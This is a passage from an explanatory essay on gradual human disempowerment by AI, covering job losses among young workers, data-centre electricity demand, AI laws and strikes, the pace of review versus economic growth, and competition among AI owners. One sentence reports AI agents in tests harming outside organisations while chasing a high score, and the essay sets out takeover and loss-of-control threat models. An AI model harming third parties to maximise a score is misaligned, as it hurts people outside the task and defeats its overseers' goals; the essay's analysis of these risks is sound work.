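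Drago and Laine predicted that companies would first stop hiring juniors and then automate increasingly senior jobs. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found something like this in American payroll records. Employment had fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development, but not among older workers in the same jobs. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom may account for part of the fall. Total employment in their data was still growing.

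People could lose influence even while they keep their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win business because they are cheaper, but their work reflects human values less well, a growing share of important work will gradually reflect less of what people want. The study does not treat relying on a chatbot as harmful in itself.

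AI already competes with households for electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, much of it for ordinary computing, and expected their use to more than double by 2030. In Ireland, they used over a fifth of the country's electricity in 2024. The Irish grid operator had already largely stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin, which shows that a country can limit their share of the electricity supply.

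AI agents in some tests have also harmed outside organisations while pursuing a high score.

There are also signs that people are steering the development and use of AI. The European Union and China have passed binding rules on AI, and in 2025 California required developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in scripts. Developers have since paused some training over safety concerns, and some of their leaders and staff have called for a slower pace.

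A company can easily end a voluntary pause when a rival pulls ahead, so the laws are better evidence of lasting control. But the writers won because studios needed scripts, and the governments passing these laws still depend on their citizens' work. These cases therefore cannot show that people would keep control if their work were no longer needed.

### How quickly people would have to respond

Slower development would help because less would change between reviews, as in the theorem about reviewing an optimizer. If elections come every four years, an economy that grows by 2 percent a year expands by about 8 percent between them, while one that grows by 20 percent a year doubles. At 20 percent growth, voters would have to decide about every five months to keep the change between elections to 8 percent.

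The forum notes describe gradual disempowerment as less urgent than a sudden takeover, because people could study it as it happened and use AI to help them respond. However, besides slow movement, the theorem also requires that the optimizer leave people able to change its objective, and gradual disempowerment would weaken that ability. Each step could be small enough to review, yet leave the reviewers with a little less income, knowledge or influence for the next review.

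An economy run with AI also differs from a single system with a fixed objective because it has millions of buyers, many firms with different aims, courts that can stop any one firm, and prices that rise when something becomes scarce. Nobody sets its objective permanently, so the proof that omitted goods fall to their minimum does not apply to it directly. The history of growth is a much better guide to such an economy than to a single powerful AI system, which might need no customers, workers or voters from the start.

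Making each AI system obey its owner would remove much of the danger from a single system. Kulveit and colleagues think this would not be enough for an economy, because the owners compete with each other. A company or country that limits its use of AI may lose to one that doesn't. Countries face a similar problem in limiting carbon emissions.

Agreement could be easier to reach on AI than on carbon, because only a few states and companies lead the field while almost every country burns fossil fuels. The forum notes rely on this, but they also describe a world in which the lead is no longer held by so few. In that world, about 20 leading developers compete across several rival blocs, and hundreds of other firms adapt their models. Customers come to prefer AI systems that play down the risks, and the people who still want honest ones control less of the economy each year.
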